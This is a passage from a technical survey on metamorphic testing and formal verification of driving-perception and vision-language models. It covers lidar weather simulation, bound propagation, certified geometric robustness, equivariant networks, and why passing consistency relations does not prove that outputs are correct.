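According to *MultiTest*, Guo, Feng and Chen's early tool LiRTest (2022) automatically alters recorded point clouds with a set of operators and checks the detectors with metamorphic relations. In *Generating Realistic and Diverse Tests for LiDAR-Based Perception Systems*, Christian, Woodlief and Elbaum (2023) edited real scans to create situations that are rare in existing data, using changes designed to keep the scans realistic. They generated more than 50,000 tests for five systems and report a low false-positive rate.

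When a large test run produces many failures, someone has to decide which ones to examine. Speth, Trien and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Oracles for Metamorphic Testing*, ran half a million tests on five lidar detectors. When they judged the boxes by IoU, about 48,000 tests failed. They then counted only failures in which another road user's box moved out of the car's expected driving lane, which left 342, few enough for a person to examine one by one.

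The number is smaller because the requirement is different, not because the detector is more accurate. If the detector places a car beside the lane when it is actually in the lane, the error could cause a crash, whereas the same shift in a car two lanes away probably wouldn't. But the rule doesn't cover the loss of a pedestrian who is on the kerb and about to step into the road. It also doesn't cover boxes that move into the lane and could make the car brake unnecessarily, for which Speth and colleagues have a separate rule.

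### Keeping camera and lidar consistent

Many driving systems combine camera images with lidar scans. If a tester adds a car to the image but not to the scan, or puts it in a different place in each, it is unclear what output the relation should require. Whether the system reports the car may depend on which sensor it weights more heavily.

*MultiTest* measures consistency by projecting the inserted car's box from the scan onto the image and calculating its IoU with the car's box there. These are the average scores for different ways of inserting cars:

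| Method | Consistency |
|---|---|
| MetaOD for the image and TauLim, another tool, for the scan | 0.01 |
| Car copied from another recording, position chosen by MultiTest | 0.30 |
| Car simulated for both sensors, random position | 0.83 |
| Car simulated for both sensors, position chosen by MultiTest | 0.82 |

The first method scores almost zero because the two tools choose positions independently. Copying a car from another recording scores poorly because the copied image can't be rotated to match the new heading. The third row shows that a consistent test can still be invalid, since a simulated car at a random position looks the same to both sensors even if it is on the pavement.

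The study tested three systems that combine camera and lidar, one that uses only lidar and one that uses only a camera. It started from 200 pairs of images and scans and inserted up to three cars in each. A search program kept an insertion only if it made the system's mistakes worse, and it gave more weight to missed objects close to the sensor. On average, the systems that returned three-dimensional boxes missed 108 objects in these tests, compared with 72 when cars were inserted at random. Both counts rely on KITTI's human labels for the original objects, so these tests need ground truth, as DeepTest's did.

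Some tests make the sensor data inconsistent on purpose. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (Dong, 2023) includes misalignment between the sensors in space and in time. On a real car, a knock can move a camera slightly without changing the correct list of obstacles. Such a relation needs a limit on the misalignment, because a large enough error again leaves two conflicting positions for every object.

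### Fog, rain and snow in a scan

Weather has to match across the sensors too, but it affects them differently. In the fog formula for camera images, a share exp(−βd) of the light from an object at distance d reaches the camera. A laser pulse travels there and back, so its share is about exp(−2βd). At 50 metres, the fog that left a camera image 22% of its contrast leaves the lidar only 5% of the light it would get in clear air. The fog can also reflect some of the pulse and add false points near the sensor.

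Bad weather blocks and weakens the laser signal, which thins out scans that are already sparse at a distance (Yoon, Jung and Yoo, *Equirectangular Point Reconstruction for Domain Adaptive Multimodal 3D Object Detection*). *Simulating Realistic Rain, Snow, and Fog Variations* (Teufel, Volk and colleagues, 2022) proposes models for adding rain, snow and fog to scans from clear days. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used physical simulation to build a benchmark of damaged scans.

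As with camera images, a fair relation has to leave out objects that the fog hides. A pedestrian 40 metres away has about 22 points in clear air, and if fog removes 90% of them, two are left. The tester can count the points that remain on each object after the change and require detection only above a minimum, such as 20 points. The simulation determines which points are removed, so this takes no extra labelling if the objects are taken from the first output.

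By 2026, researchers were also making such changes during real driving. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) alters lidar scans in 31 ways, including weather, missing beams, rotation and ghost points. Some simulations are too slow to run while driving, so the study also uses simpler versions. The simpler version of rain, for example, weakens the returns and thins out distant points.

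## Proving a relation over a whole range of inputs

Suppose a requirement is that turning a picture by up to 5 degrees either way must not change its label. A tester can try a thousand angles in that range, but if the label changes only between 2.312 and 2.314 degrees, all thousand tests may pass. Trying every angle is impossible because the angle varies continuously. A formal verifier is a program that tries to prove the relation for the whole range at once. It calculates limits that the network's output can't exceed, instead of running the network on each rotated picture.

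### One pixel and one neuron

The main method is bound propagation. The verifier represents the set of transformed images by lower and upper bounds on each pixel. It then computes bounds for every neuron, layer by layer, and compares the output bounds with the requirement.

Take a picture with one pixel of value 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), whose brightness may change by up to 0.1 either way. The network has a single neuron that computes h = max(0, 2x − 0.9), and the steering angle is 10h degrees. The limits follow in four steps:

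1. The pixel x lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. The sum 2x − 0.9 lies between −0.1 and 0.3.
3. Replacing negative values with zero leaves h between 0 and 0.3.
4. The steering angle lies between 0 and 3 degrees.

The angle for the original picture is 1 degree, so no brightness in the range changes the angle by more than 2 degrees. If the tolerance is 2 degrees, this proves the relation for infinitely many follow-up inputs.

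With more pixels, the limits can become too wide. Suppose there is a second pixel, also 0.5, and a neuron subtracts it from the first. Brightening adds the same amount to both, so the true difference is always 0. But separate limits allow one pixel to be 0.6 while the other is 0.4, so the verifier calculates a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for the difference. A verifier of this kind never proves anything false, but it can fail to prove something true, so a failed proof does not show that the relation is violated.

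One remedy is to divide the range into pieces and check each separately. With ten pieces of 0.02, the limits on the difference shrink to ±0.02. Another remedy is to keep the brightness change β in the formulas. Both pixels are then 0.5 + β, so β cancels out of their difference.

### Two copies of the network

In the example, the source picture was fixed, so its steering angle was known and the verifier had to bound only one output. If the requirement covers every picture in some range, neither output is known, and the relation is a property of two runs together. An angle of 3 degrees for the brightened picture is fine if the original gave 2 degrees, but not if it gave −5.

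*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes self-composition, the standard way to handle such properties. The verifier joins two copies of the network into one larger network that takes in both pictures and returns both outputs. A violation is then a single input to the larger network, so existing verifiers can search for it.

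Joining the copies helps most if the verifier tracks how they differ. Suppose the pixel in the example can have any value from 0 to 1, and the second picture's pixel is up to 0.1 brighter or darker. Each copy's angle lies between 0 and 11 degrees, so separate limits would allow a difference of 11 degrees. But the pixels differ by at most 0.1, so the sums differ by at most 0.2. Replacing negative values with zero can't increase a difference, so the angles differ by at most 2 degrees. This proves the relation for every starting value of the pixel. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) tracks such dependencies at every layer.

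A classifier's label has to change somewhere, and two nearly identical pictures on either side of that border will always break a relation that requires them to have the same label. Athavale and colleagues therefore require equal labels only when the network's confidence in its label for one of the two pictures is above a threshold.

### Bounding a rotated picture

Rotation is harder to bound than brightness. Each pixel of the rotated picture takes its value from a point that usually falls between four pixels of the original. The value is a weighted average of those four, and it follows a curve as the angle changes. DeepG, a tool by Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, encloses this curve between two straight lines. In their example, a picture turns by an angle φ between 0 and 45 degrees, and DeepG finds the lower line for one pixel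 as follows:

1. It samples five angles. The pixel's value falls from 0.98 at 0.1 radians (6 degrees) to 0.44 at 0.7 radians (40 degrees). The best line that stays below all five samples is 1.07 − 0.90φ.
2. Between the samples, the curve may dip below this line. DeepG calculates how fast the gap between them can change with the angle, and uses this to show that the dip is never more than 0.10.
3. It lowers the line by 0.10. The new line, 0.97 − 0.90φ, is below the curve at every angle.

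DeepG finds an upper line in the same way and repeats the process for every pixel. A general-purpose verifier then propagates the lines through the network.

### Certified rates

A picture counts as certified if the verifier proves that the network gives every transformed version the correct label. This criterion is stronger than the metamorphic relation and needs ground truth.

In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) rewrote DeepG's calculations to run on graphics processors and called their version Super-DeepG. They compared it with the original on the first 100 test pictures each from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, another standard image collection. The MNIST network has 9,618 neurons and the CIFAR-10 network has 45,216.

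| Pictures | Change | Correct when unchanged | Certified, DeepG | Certified, Super-DeepG | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation, ±30° | 98% | 98% | 98% | 211 and 0.4 |
| MNIST | Scaling, ±2% | 100% | 98% | 99% | 4.3 and 0.2 |
| MNIST | Shift, ±1 pixel | 99% | 98% | 98% | 461 and 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation, ±10° | 74% | 65% | 65% | 2,390 and 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling, ±1% | 79% | 69% | 75% | 248 and 0.8 |

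Some of the speed-up comes from the hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. Balunović and colleagues report a higher rate of 87.8% (65 of 74) for the CIFAR-10 rotation because they leave out pictures the network gets wrong even without rotation.

The rates also depend on how finely the verifier divides the range. For the MNIST rotation, both tools certified 86% with 6-degree pieces and 98% with 1-degree pieces. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) encloses each pixel's curve between piecewise linear bounds, which fit more closely than straight lines. That method certified 91% with 6-degree pieces.

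Combined changes are harder to certify. When MNIST digits could change by up to 5% in size, 5 degrees in angle, 5% in contrast and 0.01 in brightness (less than three levels on a camera's scale of 0 to 255), DeepG certified only 34% of the correctly classified ones. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, certified 92.6% of 10,000 digits under the same changes, but with a network trained to keep its certified limits narrow. Their verifier uses plain intervals, which are loose, so it splits the range very finely, into 100,000 pieces for the CIFAR-10 rotation. According to Cohen and colleagues, it never certified more than 23% on a network without such training, while Super-DeepG reached 65%.

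Yang and colleagues also applied their method to steering, using the Udacity pictures and a network with NVIDIA's design. They calculated the range of angles the network could output when a picture was rotated by up to 2 degrees. With ordinary training, the range was 180 degrees wide, which rules out nothing. The network wasn't necessarily unstable, because the calculated limits may have been too loose. With the special training, the range was 5.43 degrees wide. The angle for the unrotated picture lies inside the range, so rotation can't change the steering angle by more than the width of the range. This proves the relation DeepRoad tested, but for rotation instead of snow.

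Larger networks have lower certification rates or weaker guarantees. Balunović and colleagues tested a network with 558,000 neurons under rotations of up to 2 degrees. They certified 82% of the pictures it classified correctly, but it classified only 40% of all the pictures correctly, and each proof took about 27 minutes. On pictures of 200 kinds of object, Cohen and colleagues certified 18% for rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a network that classified about 59% of the unrotated pictures correctly. *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) handles much larger image classifiers, including vision transformers. Its method is provably sound only under certain conditions, although Zhang and colleagues found no wrong verdicts on a large set of benchmarks.

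### Beyond one picture at a time

All these proofs start from a given picture, so certifying every frame of a recorded drive would guarantee nothing about the next frame the car's camera takes.

Verifiers that join two copies of a network can cover many source pictures at once. In 2017, researchers found this infeasible with the verifiers they had, according to *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023). By 2026 it worked on small networks. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, start with an existing verifier, RaVeN, which bounds the difference between the two copies at each neuron. If the limits are too loose, their tool, SABRE, picks a neuron and treats two cases separately, one where its input is larger in the first copy and one where it is larger in the second. Each case has tighter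 limits. SABRE keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found a real violation or run out of time. It solved these numbers of problems:

| Task | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 |
| MNIST, simple network | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 |
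| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 |

Together they solved 319 of 817 problems (39%). On CIFAR-10, an older splitting method that considers one copy's neuron at a time added more than SABRE did (up to 31).

Fukuda and colleagues call the property global robustness, but the range is small for pictures. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems, both pictures stay within 2 to 12 brightness levels (out of 256) of a chosen picture, and they differ from each other by at most 1 to 3 levels per pixel. A new frame from a moving car would fall far outside that range.

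These problems also allow any small difference between the two pictures, rather than a rotation. For a fixed picture, the pixel values are known and only the angle varies. If the picture varies too, the verifier has to multiply unknown pixel values by weights that depend on an unknown angle, and the product is much harder to bound. A brightness change is easier to handle because it only adds β to each pixel.

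### Haze needs a formula

A verifier can cover a range of weather only if somebody describes the weather mathematically. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, used

new pixel = (1 − ε) · old pixel + ε · haze colour

where ε runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (nothing but haze). For a fixed picture this is a straight line in ε, so a verifier can check every level of haze up to a limit. The researchers did this for two small networks and 30 photographs of speed-limit signs. The proofs put the level at which each network first failed exactly where ordinary testing had put it, so here testing had missed nothing.

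The results also show that which network is more robust can depend on the change a proof covers. For one sign, the first network withstood haze up to 0.62 and the second up to 0.53, but the second withstood arbitrary pixel changes three times as large as the first did. A standard robustness proof, which covers arbitrary pixel changes, would therefore have favoured the wrong network for haze.

Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that uniform haze is a simplification. Their formula ignores distance, so the proof covers haze spread evenly over the image but not fog on a road. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) uses an image generator for changes that have no simple formula. Moving the generator's internal numbers in one direction adds a weather effect, and the verifier covers the whole range of that movement. The proof applies only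 to images the generator makes, so somebody still has to check that they resemble real weather.

### Networks that satisfy a relation with any weights

Instead of checking a finished network, a designer can build one that is unable to break the relation. Suppose the steering angle should change sign when the picture is mirrored. Take a picture of three pixels (a, b, c) and two neurons that share the same weights in opposite order:

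h₁ = max(0, w₁a + w₂b + w₃c)

h₂ = max(0, w₃a + w₂b + w₁c)

The steering angle is 10(h₁ − h₂) degrees. With the arbitrary weights 0.7, −0.2 and 0.4, the network gives:

| | Picture (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) | Mirrored picture (0.1, 0.5, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| h₂ | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Steering angle | 2.4° | −2.4° |

This network is untrained, so 2.4 degrees is not a meaningful steering angle, but the relation holds exactly. Mirroring swaps a and c, which swaps h₁ and h₂ and reverses the sign of their difference. This is true for every picture and any weights, so the proof doesn't need a verifier, a source picture or a tolerance.

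*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (2021) describes making neurons share weights in this way as the standard method. Convolutional layers do it for shifts by applying the same small filter at every position, so shifting the picture shifts the layer's output. *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks with Equivariance, Locality* (2024) describes how group convolutions extend this to other sets of transformations, such as rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. If every layer responds to the transformation in the right way, so does the whole network. *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks* (2018) proves that, for a broad class of symmetries and layered networks, equivariance requires every layer to be a generalised convolution.

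The output can change differently from the input. For example, *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026) presents a network for a physics problem in which rotating the input by 90 degrees must rotate the output by 180 degrees.

Sharing weights also limits what a network can learn. *What is an equivariant neural network?* (2022) gives an extreme case in which a layer that must respect all rotations of its inputs has only one adjustable number. If the relation is wrong for some pictures, as mirroring can be for American roads, the network cannot learn the exceptions.

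The guarantee is exact only for changes that move pixels onto other pixels, such as mirroring and quarter turns. Turning a picture by 5 degrees blends neighbouring pixels, so the relation holds only approximately. The guarantee can fail even for shifts, because many convolutional networks, including the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that DeepG checked, have layers that apply filters only at every second position. A one-pixel shift then gives those filters different patches of the picture.

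Fog and rain destroy information irreversibly, so they are not symmetries. For relations without a symmetry, *SMiLE* (2025) keeps the output of a network's complicated part between two simple functions, and trains the network and the functions together so that the relation provably holds. The proof uses only the simple functions, which makes it easier but can restrict the network more than the relation requires.

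## Why a satisfied relation does not show that an output is correct

Even when a proof or a network's design guarantees that a relation holds for every input, all the outputs can still be wrong, because some wrong answers behave the same way under the transformation as the right answer does.

Let f* be the function that gives the correct output for every input, and suppose the relation is valid, so that f*(T(x)) = S(f*(x)). Now take a system that always distorts the correct answer in the same way, f(x) = g(f*(x)). If g commutes with S, meaning that g(S(a)) = S(g(a)) for every output a, then

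f(T(x)) = g(f*(T(x))) = g(S(f*(x))) = S(g(f*(x))) = S(f(x))

The faulty system satisfies the relation exactly on every input, so no number of tests of that relation can distinguish it from the correct one. For an invariance relation, S leaves the output unchanged, so it commutes with every g. Invariance relations therefore can't rule out any distortion of this kind.

### Four faulty steering models

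Suppose a tester requires the steering angle to stay the same in any weather and to change sign when the road is mirrored (on roads where mirroring is fair). On a bend where the correct angle is 10 degrees to the left, written as +10, a correct model and four faulty ones give these angles:

| Model | Dry | Rain | Mirrored | Mirrored angle required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10° | 10° | −10° | −10° |
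| Adds 5° to every angle | 15° | 15° | −5° | −15° |
| Multiplies every angle by 1.3 | 13° | 13° | −13° | −13° |
| Reverses left and right | −10° | −10° | 10° | 10° |
| Always answers zero | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |

All five models pass every weather relation, and only the one with the 5-degree offset fails the mirror relation. It misses by 10 degrees on every bend, because adding 5 and then changing the sign gives −a − 5, while changing the sign first gives −a + 5. The other three distortions commute with a change of sign. The models that pass both kinds of relation include one that reverses left and right, which would leave the road at the first bend, and one that always outputs zero, regardless of the image.

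An error doesn't have to follow a formula to satisfy the metamorphic relations. A network could steer correctly on every road except one, where it steers 10 degrees too far left in all weather and 10 degrees too far right in mirrored images of that road.

An object detector can also satisfy a relation when its boxes are wrong. If it draws every box 10 pixels too far to the right, it satisfies the relation for shifted pictures but violates the one for mirrored pictures by 20 pixels. If it draws every box 10% too wide around the correct centre, it satisfies the relations for shifting, mirroring and scaling.

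### What a violation proves

A violation of a valid relation proves that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but not which. For steering, the size of the violation also shows how large the bigger error must at least be. If the angles for a dry and a rainy frame differ by 8 degrees, their errors add up to at least 8 degrees, so at least one angle is wrong by 4 degrees or more. With a tolerance of 3 degrees, the smallest violations prove only an error of about 1.5 degrees, which may be harmless.

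### Calculating the blind spot

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, use the commuting argument to calculate which mistakes a set of relations will miss. They study vision-language models that answer questions about charts. Charts suit this because a program draws them from data, so a tester can edit the data and know exactly how the answer should change. For example, doubling every value doubles the height of the tallest bar.

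The theorem assumes that a model makes the same error on the original chart and the edited one. The error then goes undetected exactly when it commutes with the change that the edit makes to the right answer. A set of edits misses only the errors that commute with all such changes. Adding an edit can therefore only reduce the range of errors missed, raising the tolerance can only increase it, and adding an invariance check does not change it.

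Two edits are enough to detect any numerical error that turns the right answer a into αa + β. An edit that multiplies the right answer by c produces a discrepancy of β(1 − c), which exposes any offset unless c is 1. An edit that adds a nonzero δ to the right answer produces a discrepancy of δ(α − 1), which exposes any wrong scale. Both discrepancies are zero only when α = 1 and β = 0, meaning the output is correct.

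The mirror relation for steering multiplies the answer by −1, so it catches the offset. To catch the other three faulty models, a tester needs a transformation that adds a known number of degrees to the correct angle. A picture from a camera turned slightly to one side might work, if the tester can justify the size of the correction. If the angle should rise by 3 degrees, the model that multiplies by 1.3 would raise it by 3.9, the reversed model would lower it by 3, and the constant model would leave it unchanged. With a tolerance of 1 degree, the model that multiplies by 1.3 would still pass, because it is off by only 0.9 degrees.

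Mixed-up labels are harder to catch. With six categories, there are 720 ways to match the labels to one another, and only one is correct. An edit that swaps two labels fails to expose 48 of the 720, including the case where the model confuses exactly those two. An edit that moves all six labels round in a cycle fails to expose only six, one of which is the correct matching. Cycling is the better edit whenever there are at least five categories. Khanbayov and Kurban also prove that two edits applied separately catch at least as many errors as the same two applied together, which is a reason not to test only combined edits.

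### The experiments on charts

The main experiment put 900 questions to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, and redrew each chart in eight styles. For 623 questions, at least three quarters of the redrawn charts produced the same answer, but 97 of the 623 original answers were wrong. An invariance check would have trusted all 97. The edits exposed these numbers of them (not every edit suits every question):

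| Edit | Errors exposed |
|---|---|
| Multiply the values | 57 of 64 |
| Add to the values | 48 of 64 |
| Delete the largest item | 4 of 24 |
| Swap two labels | 2 of 31 |
| Change the range of the axis (same answer) | 13 of 97 |

The pattern fits the theory, which predicts success for the numerical edits and almost none for the swap. The theory also predicts zero for the last row, but a real model doesn't repeat its error perfectly on every chart. Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge that this row is a weak test, because they selected the 97 errors for being stable under changes of style. Of those 97 errors, 28 were not exposed by any edit.

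In a separate comparison on 150 charts with six categories, swapping two labels flagged 8 charts and cycling all six flagged 66. This result supports cycling, but its apparent match with the theory looks like a coincidence. The paper compares the eightfold rise in flagged charts with a theoretical eightfold drop, from 48 to 6, in the number of possible errors that go unnoticed. The corresponding figure in the experiment is the share of charts that went unflagged, which fell only from 95% to 56%.

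Khanbayov and Kurban also sorted 200 wrong answers by hand and found that all were either numerical errors of the form αa + β or mixed-up labels. This finding is less informative than it seems, because any single wrong number fits αa + β for some α and β.

The method is difficult to transfer to road scenes because nobody can edit the underlying data as cleanly. Most transformations with an exactly known effect on the answer are geometric, such as shifting an image or rotating a lidar scan.

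### Ignoring changes that matter

A system can also pass invariance relations because it ignores changes it should respond to. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls a network excessively invariant if its output stays the same when a change to the input alters the right answer. Weather relations can't reveal this because they include only changes that shouldn't alter the right answer.

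To demonstrate the problem, Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that can also run in reverse. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to a standard network's 28.7%. The classifier converts a picture into a long list of numbers, only 1,000 of which decide the class. The researchers combined those 1,000 numbers from one picture with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse to produce a new picture. Each new picture looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. A search program found pictures with the same mismatch for ResNet152, an ordinary network that can't run in reverse.

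Proving that a classifier satisfies an invariance relation doesn't show that its outputs are correct if the relation covers changes that alter the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examined a classifier of handwritten digits. A proof showed that, for 87% of test pictures, the classifier would still give the original picture's correct label when every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. But changes of that size can turn one digit into another. The researchers altered a sample of digits within this limit, some by hand and some with a program that used the most similar picture of a different digit as a guide. People saw a different digit in 37% of the program's pictures and 88% of the handmade ones. The classifier agreed with people on only 60% of the program's pictures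 and 12% of the handmade ones.

The proof was sound, but the relation was invalid because it required the same label for pictures of different digits. Choosing a better measure of change would not easily solve this problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that it is as hard to construct a measure that always places pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels as it is to construct a perfect classifier.

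Driving systems can be excessively invariant too. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested VAD, a planner that receives camera pictures and the car's own speed and motion. When they blanked every picture, VAD could no longer detect objects, but its planned path got only slightly worse. Such a planner would easily satisfy relations for fog and rain. When they set the car's speed to 100 metres per second, the planned paths became wildly impractical. The pictures matter so little partly because the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the dataset, so a planner can usually do well by continuing as before.

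Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, found something similar in vision-language models. They corrupted driving images in 15 ways, including fog, rain and camera failure. On questions about what the car would do next, the average human score fell from 69.5 to 54.1, while GPT-4o's fell only from 45.4 to 44.3. This makes GPT-4o look more robust than people, but on multiple-choice questions about what other road users were doing, it got 59.0% right with the original image and 59.5% with a black one. LLaVA-1.5 answered "Going ahead" under every kind of corruption, making it a real example of a model like the steering model that always outputs zero.

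At least one model did use the pictures. The larger Qwen2-VL's score on the same questions fell from 60.0% to 23.5% when the picture was black. These models are now old, but Mammen (2026) tested five newer ones in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* and again found that the effect of damaged pictures varied by model, dataset and type of input.

### Relations that demand a change

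Adding relations under which the output must change partly addresses this problem. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) turned 24 clear street scenes into foggy, rainy and snowy ones and asked six small open models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. The models changed their answers in 13.4% to 39.3% of cases.

Those low shares don't necessarily mean the models did badly, because the right answer doesn't change for every question. A model that answered at random would change its answer half the time. PaliGemma changed its answers most often and got 67% of the weather questions right, while LLaVA-OneVision changed them less often (32.6%) and got 78% right. An unstable model can therefore score well on a relation that only requires some change, so the relation needs to specify what the new output should be.

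Negating a yes-or-no question should reverse the answer. Gangisetty and colleagues found that six models were about 80% to 87% consistent when a question was reworded without changing its meaning. When the question was negated, five of them got between 37% and 52% right, and the sixth got 73%. A model that always says yes passes every rewording test but fails every negation test. A model that always gives the wrong answer passes both, just as the reversed steering model passes the mirror relation.

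### One correct label for a whole orbit

Exact relations become much more useful once the tester has a label. Suppose a system satisfies a valid relation exactly for every transformation in a family, and its output for one input x₀ is correct. Then for every T in the family,

f(T(x₀)) = S(f(x₀)) = S(f*(x₀)) = f*(T(x₀))

so every output in the orbit of x₀ is correct. If a label confirms that 10 degrees to the left is right for a dry frame, exact weather and mirror relations guarantee 10 degrees to the left in all the weather they cover, and 10 degrees to the right in the mirrored pictures. The certified digits in the last section are an application of this result, because each certificate combines one label with a proof that covers every rotation in the range.

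If S can be undone, as a change of sign can, one wrong output also means that every output in the orbit is wrong.

However, a label covers only its own orbit, and the next frame of a drive usually belongs to a different one. The choice of which frame to label also matters. On a straight road, the correct angle is zero, and the last three faulty models in the steering table all output zero. One label there would confirm that a model's outputs are correct across the whole orbit, even if the model reverses left and right on every bend.

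A tester can instead draw orbits at random and label one picture from each. The earlier calculation for violation rates then applies to whole orbits, so if all 299 sampled orbits are correct, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of orbits are wrong. Without exact relations, the same 299 labels would support that claim only for the kind of picture labelled, not for its foggy and mirrored versions.

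Tolerances weaken the guarantee. If the output for the labelled picture is off by up to 0.5 degrees, and the output for each foggy version may differ from it by up to 1 degree, the foggy outputs may be off by up to 1.5 degrees. If the tester compares each version only with the one before, the tolerances add up and the limit is looser. If no picture is labelled, satisfying the relation does not limit the error.

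### Robots that began with a success

*Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* gives an idea of how much a tolerance can weaken a test in practice. It tested five models that turn camera pictures and an instruction, such as "pick the apple", into robot arm movements. The researchers collected 1,864 simulated runs in which the robot completed its task, so every source run in effect had a correct label.

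The researchers then changed each run in five ways. Replacing the verb with a synonym, adding an object away from the target, and changing the brightness should leave the arm's path unchanged. Negating the instruction or moving the target should change it. This added 9,320 follow-up runs, for a total of 11,184. They compared paths by the Fréchet distance, which is roughly the largest gap between two paths when their points are paired in sequence to keep that gap as small as possible.

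A separate program checked whether the robot had completed the task, and 4,295 follow-up runs (46%) failed this check. Many of them still satisfied the relation:

| Distance threshold | Runs that satisfied the relation | Failed the task anyway | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 2,138 | 640 | 30% |
| 0.2 m | 4,810 | 1,776 | 37% |
| 0.3 m | 7,020 | 2,877 | 41% |

Every source run had succeeded, but even at the strictest setting, satisfying the relation only reduced the chance of failure from 46% to 30%. At the loosest setting, the relations missed two thirds of task failures.

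One task was to place an object within 5 centimetres of another, so a robot arm could stay within the 10-centimetre tolerance and still miss. The relations also compare only the position and orientation of the end of the arm, so a robot that followed the right path but never closed its gripper would pass.

Some of the misses may be harmless, because a fifth of the follow-up runs used a negated instruction. A robot that correctly stayed still in those runs would satisfy the relation but fail the ordinary check for a completed task.

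The number of violations is a poor measure of how well the robots performed, because the researchers set the three thresholds at about the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances they had measured. But the violations revealed problems that the task check did not detect. Two experts who watched videos of 192 failures found collisions, unstable movements and needless detours, some of them in runs where the robot had completed its task.

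### Consistency as evidence

A tester might object that this is too strict, because few developers would release a model that reverses left and right, and the consistent answers of released models tend to be right. The chart experiment supports the point about consistent answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was wrong on about 30% of all 900 questions. Its error rate was 16% on questions where it gave the same answer for at least three quarters of the redrawn charts, and about 64% on the rest. Agreement is therefore evidence that an answer is correct, but about one in six of the consistent answers was still wrong.

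Stability can also help rank models. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, compared 150 ImageNet classifiers on images altered by quarter turns, half turns or the removal of colour. If a classifier gives an image and its altered version the same label, with confidences p and p′, the pair scores √(p · p′). Otherwise it scores zero. The average score can be computed without ground-truth labels, but it tracked accuracy closely, with correlations above 0.9 for rotation on most of the test sets.

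The correlation depended heavily on the measure. When the researchers compared the full lists of class probabilities instead, it was strong on the standard test pictures (−0.86, negative because a lower value meant a steadier model) but ranged from −0.30 to +0.13 on three harder sets. Fourteen networks trained with heavy data augmentation also departed from the trend on one set of difficult photographs. According to the paper, which covers only classification, networks with built-in invariance may not follow the trend either.

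The correlation depends on which models are in the sample. A network that always answered "goldfish" with full confidence would get a perfect invariance score but classify only one ImageNet picture in 1,000 correctly. The sample had no such network to weaken the correlation, because all 150 classifiers had been trained to be accurate. The result therefore supports choosing the more invariant of two ordinary classifiers, but it gives little reason to trust a particular output.

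For single answers, whether agreement shows correctness depends on whether the model's mistakes differ from one another. A companion paper, *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), shows when agreement guarantees a correct answer. If a model answers the same question about many redrawn versions of a chart, and no single wrong answer makes up more than half of the wrong ones, then any answer given more than half the time must be right. If all the wrong answers are the same, even 99% agreement does not guarantee that the answer is right.

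On charts where the most common answer was wrong, that answer typically made up between two thirds and three quarters of all wrong answers, so agreement would have to exceed that share to guarantee anything. On half of these charts it would have to be higher still, and a tester without labels can't tell which ones.

Agreement still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. A randomly drawn right answer had higher agreement than a randomly drawn wrong one 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model (counting ties as half). This held only when agreement was measured and not used as a training target. When Khanbayov and Kurban trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own majority answers, its answers agreed more often on chart types left out of training, but the accuracy of its majority answers on those charts fell in all five runs, by 10 to 27 percentage points.

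## Training on the transformations used for testing

When a network fails in artificial fog, the obvious fix is to train it on foggy pictures. DeepTest and MetaOD each retrained a network on pictures they had generated, and Baidu suggested something similar for Apollo's lidar software. Such training usually reduces violations, but it also changes what the test can show, because the network has learned from the same kind of picture.

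### The relation as a training objective

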